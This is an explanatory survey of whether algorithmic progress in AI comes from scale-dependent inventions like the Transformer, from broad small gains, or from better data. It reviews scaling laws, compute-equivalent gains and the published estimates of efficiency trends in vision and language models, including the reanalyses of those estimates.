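# Does algorithmic progress in AI come from scale-dependent innovations or from broad gains?

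## What algorithmic progress means and how a gain can depend on scale

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. A developer today can match a language model from five years ago with much less computation, because network designs, training procedures and training texts have all improved. The best-known estimate for language models is a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. Most researchers who have studied the question think the reduction is large, but they disagree about its source. It may come from a long series of improvements that help every training run, from a few inventions whose advantage grows with the size of the run, or from better data.

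The term "algorithmic progress" is a little loose, because many estimates of it include gains from data. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore uses "software progress" instead, but the older term is still the common one.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training procedure corrects it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had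 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much.

Researchers score a trained model by its loss or by its results on benchmarks. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit text the model never saw in training, so lower is better. A loss of 2.3, in the natural-logarithm units most papers use, means the model gave the correct token a probability of one in ten on (geometric) average. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. Loss changes smoothly, and researchers can compare it even for tiny models. Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, but small models often score no better than chance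 on them, and after a few years every good model may score near the maximum.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of compute, or of model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss fell as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by the same percentage. The power, called the scaling exponent, was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowered the loss by 11%. Because this exponent is so small, a new technique that lowers the loss by only 5% is worth as much, on this curve, as 2.8 times the compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the fact that it holds over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict the results of a large training run from small ones.

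No model can predict text perfectly, since writers have real choices about what comes next. The loss that would remain however large the model and its training run is the irreducible loss, and many later scaling laws include it as a separate term. The best-known example comes from the 2022 study of a DeepMind model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. If a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it. This exponent is not comparable with Kaplan's 0.05 because Kaplan's describes the whole loss.

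The Kaplan and Chinchilla papers also gave different rules for dividing compute between model size and training data. Under the Kaplan rule, ten times more compute should go toward a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more data. The Chinchilla rule increases both about 3.2 times, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

The dispute also concerns a few network designs. One is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which was the standard design for language models before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, with trained "gates" that control how much of the summary is kept at each step. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the design makes poor use of chips built for parallel work.

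The Transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, drops the running summary. It uses a mechanism called attention, which gives each token direct access to other tokens in the passage, however far back they are. Training can also process the whole passage at once. Nearly all current language models are based on the Transformer.

A mixture of experts is a Transformer that replaces one large block in each layer with many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router that sends each token through one or two of them. The model can then have far more parameters without a matching rise in the arithmetic per token. In an ordinary Transformer, which researchers call dense, every token passes through the whole network.

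### The compute-equivalent gain

A technique that adds ten percentage points on a mathematics benchmark is hard to compare with one that lowers the loss by 3%, because the scores share no unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common unit. They take a model that uses the new technique and compute C, measure its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it. Both runs should use their compute as efficiently as the method allows. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so if the old method needs five times as much compute, the gain is 5. Some researchers multiply the gain by the actual compute and call the product "effective compute". With a gain of 5, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

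Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because more compute tends to help with every task, while giving a model a calculator helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also calculated each gain only at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique, and left open how the gains would change with training compute.

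In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) take up that question by treating the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(10²⁰) = 4, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match what the old one does with 10²⁰. A multiplier is the value of this function at one compute budget, and the reference algorithm is the older method used as the baseline for measuring the gain.

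An innovation is scale-invariant if f(C) has the same value at every budget, and scale-dependent if it does not. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the difference with two imaginary improvements that both save 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale-invariant one still saves 2×, while the scale-dependent one might save 1,000×. If researchers knew in advance that an innovation was scale-invariant, they could measure its gain with a single test at any budget they could afford. Otherwise they have to test at many budgets, including the largest ones, which matter most and which few researchers can afford.

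### Parallel lines and diverging lines

The same distinction can be shown on a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and loss, minus its irreducible part, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. A power law is then a straight line sloping down, and the scaling exponent is its steepness. At a given loss, the horizontal distance between the old method's line and the new one's represents the ratio of their compute budgets, which is the compute-equivalent gain.

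If the lines are parallel, the distance is the same at every height and the gain is a constant. If the new line is steeper, the two spread apart towards the right and the gain grows with the budget. Write the old method's curve as A × C^(−a) and the new one's as B × C^(−b), and solve for the budgets that give equal loss:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

With equal exponents, a = b, the last factor is C to the power zero, or 1, and only a constant remains. With b larger than a, the gain rises as a power of compute. Exponents of 0.07 and 0.10 look almost alike, yet they give C^0.3, a gain that doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. (If the new line is the flatter one, the gain shrinks with scale, and past the point where the lines cross the new method is the worse choice.)

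Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the parallel case in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. An innovation with a 2× "compute multiplier" shifts the curve so that a developer gets 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The cost halves at both scales. Amodei counts in dollars and includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, so his multiplier covers somewhat more than a saving in FLOP.

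A gain can also depend on scale without a neat change of slope. The standard example is the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. Under the Kaplan rule, tokens per parameter fall by a factor of almost three with each tenfold increase in compute, while under the Chinchilla rule they stay about level. The two rules nearly agree at some compute budget. Above that budget, a developer who follows the Kaplan rule builds models that are increasingly oversized for their data, so switching to the Chinchilla rule saves more compute as the budget grows.

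### A toy example

Take two invented methods and one old one. Method X always saves 3× over the old method. Method Y also saves 3× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its saving doubles with every tenfold rise in compute. Let the budget C at which the comparison takes place start at 10²⁰ FLOP and grow 4.1× a year, the growth rate for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues use. (Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a figure of 4–5× a year.)

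| Year | Budget C (FLOP) | Saving from X | Saving from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3× | 3.0× |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 3× | 4.6× |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 3× | 7.0× |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3× | 10.7× |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10²² | 3× | 16.4× |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3× | 25.1× |

Y's saving grows by about 1.5× a year, even though nobody invented anything after year 0, since 4.1 raised to the power 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) is 1.53. Doubling for each tenfold rise is a realistic choice because the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small LSTMs and Transformers imply a factor of about 1.9.

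Suppose instead that researchers start with X and then find one new scale-invariant trick every year, each worth 1.53×. By year 5 the total saving at the largest budget is again 25×, and each year's leading models alone don't show which history occurred. A small laboratory could find out by retraining the old and new methods at 10²⁰ FLOP in year 5. It would measure a saving of 3× in the history with method Y and 25× in the one with yearly tricks. But it has to compare the methods across time or across budgets, because a single ablation (an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure its contribution) gives 3× for both X and Y if run only at 10²⁰ FLOP.

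The choice of reference algorithm matters as much as the budget. The developers using Y appear to improve by half every year when compared with the old method, but they have made no algorithmic progress when compared with Y as it stood in year 0, and both statements are correct.

Scale can be measured by either method's compute. In f(C), C is the old method's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the new model's. Method Y needs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the old method at 10²¹, so "sixfold at 10²¹" and "sixfold at 1.7 × 10²⁰" describe the same pair of runs. The choice makes no difference for X, but it changes how fast Y's gain appears to grow. If the 4.1× a year is growth in the compute developers actually use for runs with Y, the compute the old method would need to match them grows faster still, and the measured gain rises by about 1.8× a year instead of the 1.5× in the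 table.

### Three accounts of the gains

On the broad-gains account, progress is the sum of steady work by many people. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while 10×. If such gains multiply, fifty-five improvements of 1.2× would make a factor of 22,000. Over eleven years, that is five improvements a year, which is plausible for a field of this size. The account fits a smooth historical trend well, but supporting it requires naming the improvements and showing that their gains still multiply when a developer uses them together.

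Gundlach and colleagues defend the scale-dependent account. They attribute most of the saving to the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer and to the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. On this account, the trend is smooth because compute budgets grow smoothly, as with method Y, even if inventions are rare and irregular. The account is hard to confirm because developers no longer train LSTMs at the largest budgets, so researchers have to extrapolate LSTM performance well beyond the range that anyone has measured.

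The third candidate is data. In its post, Epoch AI credits the best statement of this account to Beren Millidge, who argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, heavily processed and often synthetic text (text written by other models), much of it aimed at tasks they want their models to do well. Epoch AI finds support in a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from almost six years later. Their architectures do not look different enough to explain the enormous gap in efficiency implied by estimates of rapid progress. Data gains are hard to measure because changing the training text also changes what counts as a fair text for measuring loss. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from benchmarks, where a developer can raise a score with targeted data without making the model much better at anything else.

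The accounts are compatible. If gains multiply, a 300-fold saving could consist of 3× from scale-invariant tricks, 25× from a scale-dependent design and 4× from data. Researchers usually calculate each source's share using logarithms, so that the shares add up to 100%. By that measure, the scale-dependent design contributes 56%. At 10²⁰ FLOP, however, where that design (method Y) saves only 3×, the total saving drops to 36-fold and the design's share to 31%. Each source's share therefore depends on the compute budget. The categories can also overlap, since better data may itself make the line steeper, and that improvement would then count as both a data gain and a scale-dependent one.

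Forecasters care about this distinction because many of their models treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute that improves regardless of the size of the run. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) does this, and its documentation lists the failure to capture variation across scales as a limitation. If the broad-gains account is right, efficiency can keep improving while budgets stay flat. If most of the gains came from a few scale-dependent designs, much of the measured progress would stop if budgets stopped growing. If most came from better data, the pace depends on how long developers can keep improving the data. The accounts also have different implications for catch-up progress (reaching an existing capability with less compute) and frontier progress (reaching new capabilities with the largest budgets). A developer with a small budget gets the full benefit of method X but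 only a fraction of what method Y gives the leaders.

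## Estimates from the records of published models

Later work builds on measurements that began with image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, more accurately than any earlier system. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

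### Retraining to a 2012 standard

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI set the target at AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1%, the share of test images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They trained open-source versions of later networks, mostly with the suggested settings, and counted the epochs (passes through the training images) each needed to reach the target. They multiplied epochs by images per epoch and FLOP per image to get the training compute. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

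EfficientNet-b0 reached the target in 4 epochs where AlexNet had taken 90, and each epoch took half as much arithmetic. These two factors changed by different amounts in other networks. GoogLeNet, from 2014, cut the number of epochs 11-fold, but each epoch took 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet's, so the total arithmetic fell only 4.3-fold.

The 44× estimate is sensitive to details that have little to do with new inventions. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each training update, and this often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by 2–4×. Other details lowered the estimate. The newer networks' designers had tuned them for much higher accuracy than AlexNet's, and ResNet-50, for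 example, became 2.1 times more efficient at AlexNet's level when Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size.

A fixed target can also miss progress altogether. The network VGG-11 was ultimately more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed more compute to reach any accuracy that both could achieve. By this measure VGG-11 was worse than AlexNet, although a developer with a larger budget would have preferred it.

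Hernandez and Brown made rougher comparisons for a higher ImageNet target and for three other tasks, using figures from published work:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Saving | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's level | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44× | 6 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's level | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
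| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

(OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post about the same results, gives three months for Dota 2.) The two ImageNet rates are almost the same, but the translation rates are at least about three times as fast. Both older translation systems used LSTMs, so those rows compare the same two designs that Gundlach and colleagues later made central to the scale-dependent account. The Go and Dota 2 figures each come from one group improving its own system over a short time, and Hernandez and Brown warned against reading them as rates for a whole field.

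Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute for the largest training runs had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency at AlexNet's level. This multiplication works only if an efficiency gain measured on AlexNet-sized runs also holds for the largest runs of 2018. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper and thought 25× was probably too low, partly because a target taken from an existing system leaves out the algorithmic progress that made the system possible. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

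### Fitting a trend to published vision models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did no retraining. They took the published ImageNet results of more than a hundred networks, estimated the training compute of each from its design or from the hardware and time its developers had used, and fitted one equation to the whole set. Their measure of performance was top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess:

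accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = c₀ + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

d = d₀ + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or images limits accuracy. Doubling compute adds 0.107 to c (0.154 times the natural logarithm of 2), and a year of progress adds 0.159, so about eight months of progress has the same effect as doubling compute. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and got an average of nine months for this figure, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They could not distinguish the yearly term for images from zero, and concluded that progress in vision had mainly saved compute.

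Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit between algorithms, compute and data. Suppose we turn AlexNet into a later network by changing the year, the compute and the number of images one at a time. The improvement at each step depends on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all orders. Algorithms got 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a network of the mid-2010s, but 25% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a much larger and later network. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a shorter account of the work, puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

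They objected to the earlier method mainly because its estimate of progress depends on the accuracy target. Using fixed targets, they found that the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84% and every 0.7 months at 88%. Hernandez and Brown had seen no such pattern between their two ImageNet targets, but those covered a narrower range. Higher accuracy generally takes a larger training run, so scale-dependent innovations would be expected to save more at higher targets. The evidence is weak, however, because few networks had reached 88%, and if an old design's accuracy levels off below the target, no amount of compute would get it there, so any design that does reach the target looks like an enormous advance.

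Erdil and Besiroglu knew that a new design might help only in large runs. They cite an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Transformer for images the same compute as a digit-reading network from 1989, and the Transformer did badly. They therefore used each network at the size its developers had trained, reasoning that developers choose designs that suit their budgets. This is a sensible way to measure the progress that happened, but the equation has one rate of improvement for every size of run and every year. They say they chose a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a changing one.

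### The language-model estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected about 410 language models from 226 papers. Each had been tested on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the necessary information. Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from each paper for the main estimate, which removed about 50 more. Papers usually report results on these tests as perplexity, which is e (2.718…) raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity is better.

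They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let the value of each parameter and each token grow with the calendar:

L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of what Ho and colleagues call effective parameters and effective data. A model built in year t with N parameters does as well as one with N × e^(gt) parameters built with the methods of the reference date. A and B differ between the three test texts, while the other constants are the same for all of them. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Adding it back as a check hardly changed the halving time.

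Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The preprint's central values imply that g is about 0.06 a year and h about 0.90. At those rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and doubles every 8.7 months. The median doubling time over resampled data was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The "eight months" that many later writers quote comes from this median.

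Nearly all of the fitted progress is therefore in h. Taken at face value, the fit implies that developers needed about 2.5 times less text each year to reach the same loss, while the number of parameters they needed barely changed. This split is unreliable because a higher g with a lower h fits the data almost equally well. Even with a reliable value of h, we could not tell whether algorithms had become better at using text or the text itself had improved, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The 22,000-fold figure they derive from these rates could therefore include a good deal of the data gains described in the third account.

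Ho and colleagues also cite a result from another group, which re-created a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text while keeping the training set the same size lowered the model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the change in training text was equivalent to almost four years of progress. Some of the improvement must come from both training and testing on Wikipedia, but they expect this problem to affect only a few models in their set.

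### The 22,000-fold total and the share of compute

The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, which Ho and colleagues call naive. Requirements that halve every 7.5 months fall by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years. The nine years run from 2014, the date of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute, to 2023. Later papers, including one by Gundlach and colleagues, usually give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.

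Because the gains compound over nine years, the total depends heavily on the estimated halving time. The preprint's halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, while the 6.1 months in the version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024 gives about 210,000. The rounded ends of the preprint's interval, 14 and 5 months, give about 200 and about 3 million. Anyone who tries to account for the 22,000× innovation by innovation is therefore trying to explain a total that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

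The two versions differ in several of their results, although both give "8 months" as the headline:

| Result | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred equation | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3–11.3) |
| Halving time, several equations pooled | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |
| Gain from the Transformer at 10²² FLOP | 6.6× | 8.4× |
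| Gain from the Transformer at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3–45.7) | 9.6× (90% interval 4.3–34.5) |
| Gain from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 1.75–4× | 1.25–1.6× |

Over the same nine years, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the gain from algorithms gives a 22 billion-fold increase in effective compute, and on a log scale, nearly 60% of that increase comes from using more compute. In a Shapley analysis, Ho and colleagues attribute an even larger share to scaling, crediting 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data and 5–40% to algorithms. In the preprint, algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 19% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 5% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later. Ho and colleagues think the algorithmic share fell because compute budgets grew so fast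 after 2018, and they saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

### How much of the gain the Transformer gets

Ho and colleagues measured the Transformer's contribution by adding to their equation a constant that multiplies the loss of every Transformer in the dataset. The dataset had 103 Transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In the preprint, the fitted constant lowers the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, this reduction is equivalent to a 7.2× gain in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the conference version, the figures are 5.4% and 9.6×.

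Gundlach and colleagues, however, write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60× gain to the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer. Neither version's main estimate is close to that. The number probably comes from the 61× that Hernandez and Brown calculated for translation, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example in both versions just before giving their own estimate. The difference affects how much of the total progress is attributed to the Transformer. If the total is 22,000×, a 7.2× gain is 20% of it in logarithms, and a 60× gain is 41%. Gundlach and colleagues also describe their own extrapolated figure of 77× for runs of 2017 size as slightly larger than earlier estimates, but it is eight to eleven times what Ho and colleagues found.

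The lower figure is not strong evidence against the Transformer's gain depending on scale, though. It comes from a constant that lowers the loss by the same percentage in every run, which can produce only a nearly constant saving in compute. In the preprint, the gain rises only from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true gain is small in small runs and large in large ones, the fitted constant would be some average over the models in the set, many of which were small. Ho and colleagues list other reasons the figure could be too low. Transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do, and the estimate does not control for how much text a model could process at once. Several of their alternative equations also gave a notably larger gain.

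They treated Chinchilla scaling differently, calculating its gain from the two scaling laws instead of fitting it to the published models. This gain does grow with the compute budget. In the conference version, it is 1.25× for a training run on the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6× for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

### A gain that depends on the date

All three studies describe progress with a multiplier that depends on when developers train a model, not on how much compute they use. Hernandez and Brown measured the multiplier at one level of accuracy and applied it to the largest runs. In the equations for vision and language, the year is a separate term, so every run in a given year gets the same multiplier. Taken literally, the 22,000× multiplier means that a developer in 2023 with 10¹⁸ FLOP could match a model built with 2014 methods and 2.2 × 10²² FLOP.

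Ho and colleagues do not believe this. They write that no gain in their data reaches even 10,000×, and that some recent innovations may do little or nothing in small runs, where older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also warns against using the fitted equation to predict the performance of models with small budgets.

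They also tried equations in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time, which is one way for a gain to depend on scale. The preferred equation explained about 91% of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit, and the alternatives typically explained between 88% and 91%. This difference is too small to be a good reason for choosing one account of progress over another.

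The record cannot separate the accounts better because training compute grew steadily over time. At the largest budgets, one scale-dependent invention therefore looks the same as steady yearly progress, as method Y did in the toy example. To tell the two apart, researchers need models that break this pattern, either very large early ones or small recent ones trained as well as possible. Nobody trained very large models early on. Small recent models exist, but many different laboratories trained them on different texts and tested them in different ways, and this variation can easily hide a difference in slope.

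Ho and colleagues made two checks that bear on the dispute, and both were inconclusive. If the Transformer had caused most of the trend, progress among other designs should have been much slower. They refitted the equation in the preprint with Transformers excluded and got a similar halving time, 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are consistent with no progress. They then tested whether the pace had changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. It was markedly faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and only slightly faster after the other dates. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and noted that their method could miss smaller changes.

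Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers may choose how much compute to spend partly based on how good their algorithms are. This further problem would remain even if the gains did not depend on scale.

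## Reanalyses of the language-model record

Ho and colleagues' equation gives all models from the same date the same algorithmic quality. Whitfill observes that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI better ones than a university group. Such differences would merely add scatter if they were unrelated to the size of the training run, but they probably are related, because a developer can learn how good its methods are from small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the full run.

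### How selection biases the fitted rate

Whitfill works through a simplified case in which loss depends only on the amount of training data and has no irreducible part. Let h be the yearly growth rate of effective data, as before, and let u be how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for their date. Nobody observes u. The true relation is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βht − βu

In this simplified form, Ho and colleagues' method fits the same equation without the last term. If developers with better methods also use more data, loss falls with D partly because of the better methods, but the fit attributes the whole decline to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, an error econometricians call omitted-variable bias.

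The effect on h takes another step. Let s be the yearly growth rate of dataset size, V the variance of ln D around its trend over time, and K the covariance of ln D and u, which is positive when better methods go with more data. Whitfill's results can be rearranged as

β̂ = β × (1 + K/V)

ĥ + s = (h + s) / (1 + K/V)

where the hats mark fitted values. The record fixes how fast loss fell along the trend, which is β(h + s) a year. If β̂ is too high, ĥ + s must be too low by the same factor, and since s is known, the whole error falls on ĥ. Positive selection therefore makes algorithmic progress look too slow, and negative selection makes it look too fast. (The proof assumes that K is greater than −V, so the selection cannot be too strongly negative.)

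Small errors in β cause large errors in the fitted h. Suppose that the true h is 0.45 and s is 1, so datasets grow 2.7× a year. Overestimating β by 20% lowers the fitted h to 0.21, and underestimating β by 20% raises it to 0.81.

Whitfill gives an argument for each direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since skill in data engineering and skill in algorithms tend to go together. But a company with much better algorithms might release the leading model after a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one.

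To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' record, and set true progress at 45% a year. The fit gave an average of 16.5% a year when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

### The factor of nine

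Whitfill's most quoted number comes from a comparison of exponents. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Yearly progress is the fitted effect of time divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes progress about nine times slower. The nine applies to the growth rate. At a ninth of the rate, nine years bring only as much progress as one year did before, and the 22,000-fold saving shrinks to about 3-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as about an order of magnitude, which a reader could easily take to mean 2,200-fold.)

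Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents are not really comparable. The 0.37 comes from a re-estimate of the Chinchilla law, and the original value of 0.28 would make the factor seven. Both values describe only the loss above the irreducible level. Ho and colleagues' main equation has no irreducible term, which should make its exponents smaller. They gave little weight to this explanation for the gap because adding the term hardly changed their exponents. But the fit with that term put the irreducible loss for WikiText-103 at about zero, so the check is weak evidence. They prefer to explain the gap by the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes.

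Whitfill's equations also show that selection cannot explain the whole gap, because algorithms would then have had to get worse every year. If selection had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, then 1 + K/V would be 0.11. With Ho and colleagues' fitted h of 0.90, the true h would be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year. They grew much faster. Many early models trained only on a benchmark's training text, which is about a million tokens for the Penn Treebank, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion.

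The objection is still serious because it would hold even with a smaller gap. If s is 1, a true β of 0.08 instead of 0.04 would reduce h to zero in the simplified model.

### Ho's reply and the wider interval

Anson Ho, first author on the language-model study, conceded most of this in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho wrote that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is "clearly false", accepted that growth could be up to nine times slower, and said the argument could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

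Ho nevertheless thinks that training compute requirements fall several-fold each year. Different estimation methods and figures from AI companies all give fast rates. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Ho converts the difference into a compute saving of 2–5× a year.

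The agreement between methods is weak evidence because most of them rely on similar records of published models and, as Ho says, share similar weaknesses. The GPT-3 comparison is better because it holds compute fixed, but it still needs a slope to convert a difference in scores into a difference in compute, and Ho takes that from GPT models released at different dates. Even so, the ninefold correction would leave a saving of less than 2× over those five years, which is hard to reconcile with such a large improvement. Ho's best guess is 10× a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

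Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code. Ho says that it did not change the numbers very much and that the central estimate is still 3× a year. However, the newsletter's 95% interval is 1.5× to 64× a year, whereas the preprint's headline interval of 5 to 14 months was equivalent to 1.8× to 5.3× a year.

The new interval of 1.5× to 64× a year seems to be wider mostly because it is the pooled range from several equations, while the preprint's headline came from the preferred equation alone. The interval is equivalent to a halving time of about 2 to 22 months, which matches the pooled result in the conference version. The preprint's pooled range was also much wider than its headline. Ho attributes the widening to updated data, but this is probably only part of the reason. Over nine years, the slow end of the new interval gives a total saving of about 38-fold, and the fast end gives more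 than 10¹⁶-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end.

### Compute and the calendar rose together

We would expect such a wide interval from a record in which training runs grew steadily larger. Two invented histories show why. In both, leading developers quadruple their compute every year, and the loss (ignoring any irreducible part) starts at 4.00.

In the hypothetical history of steady ideas, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and each year's new ideas double the efficiency of every training run. In the history of one steep design, researchers invent a single method in year 0, whose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.075, and nothing afterwards.

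| Year | Leading budget | Leading model's loss, both histories | Loss at the year-0 budget, steady ideas | Loss at the year-0 budget, one steep design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4× | 3.61 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 16× | 3.25 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 64× | 2.93 | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 256× | 2.64 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1,024× | 2.38 | 3.36 | 4.00 |

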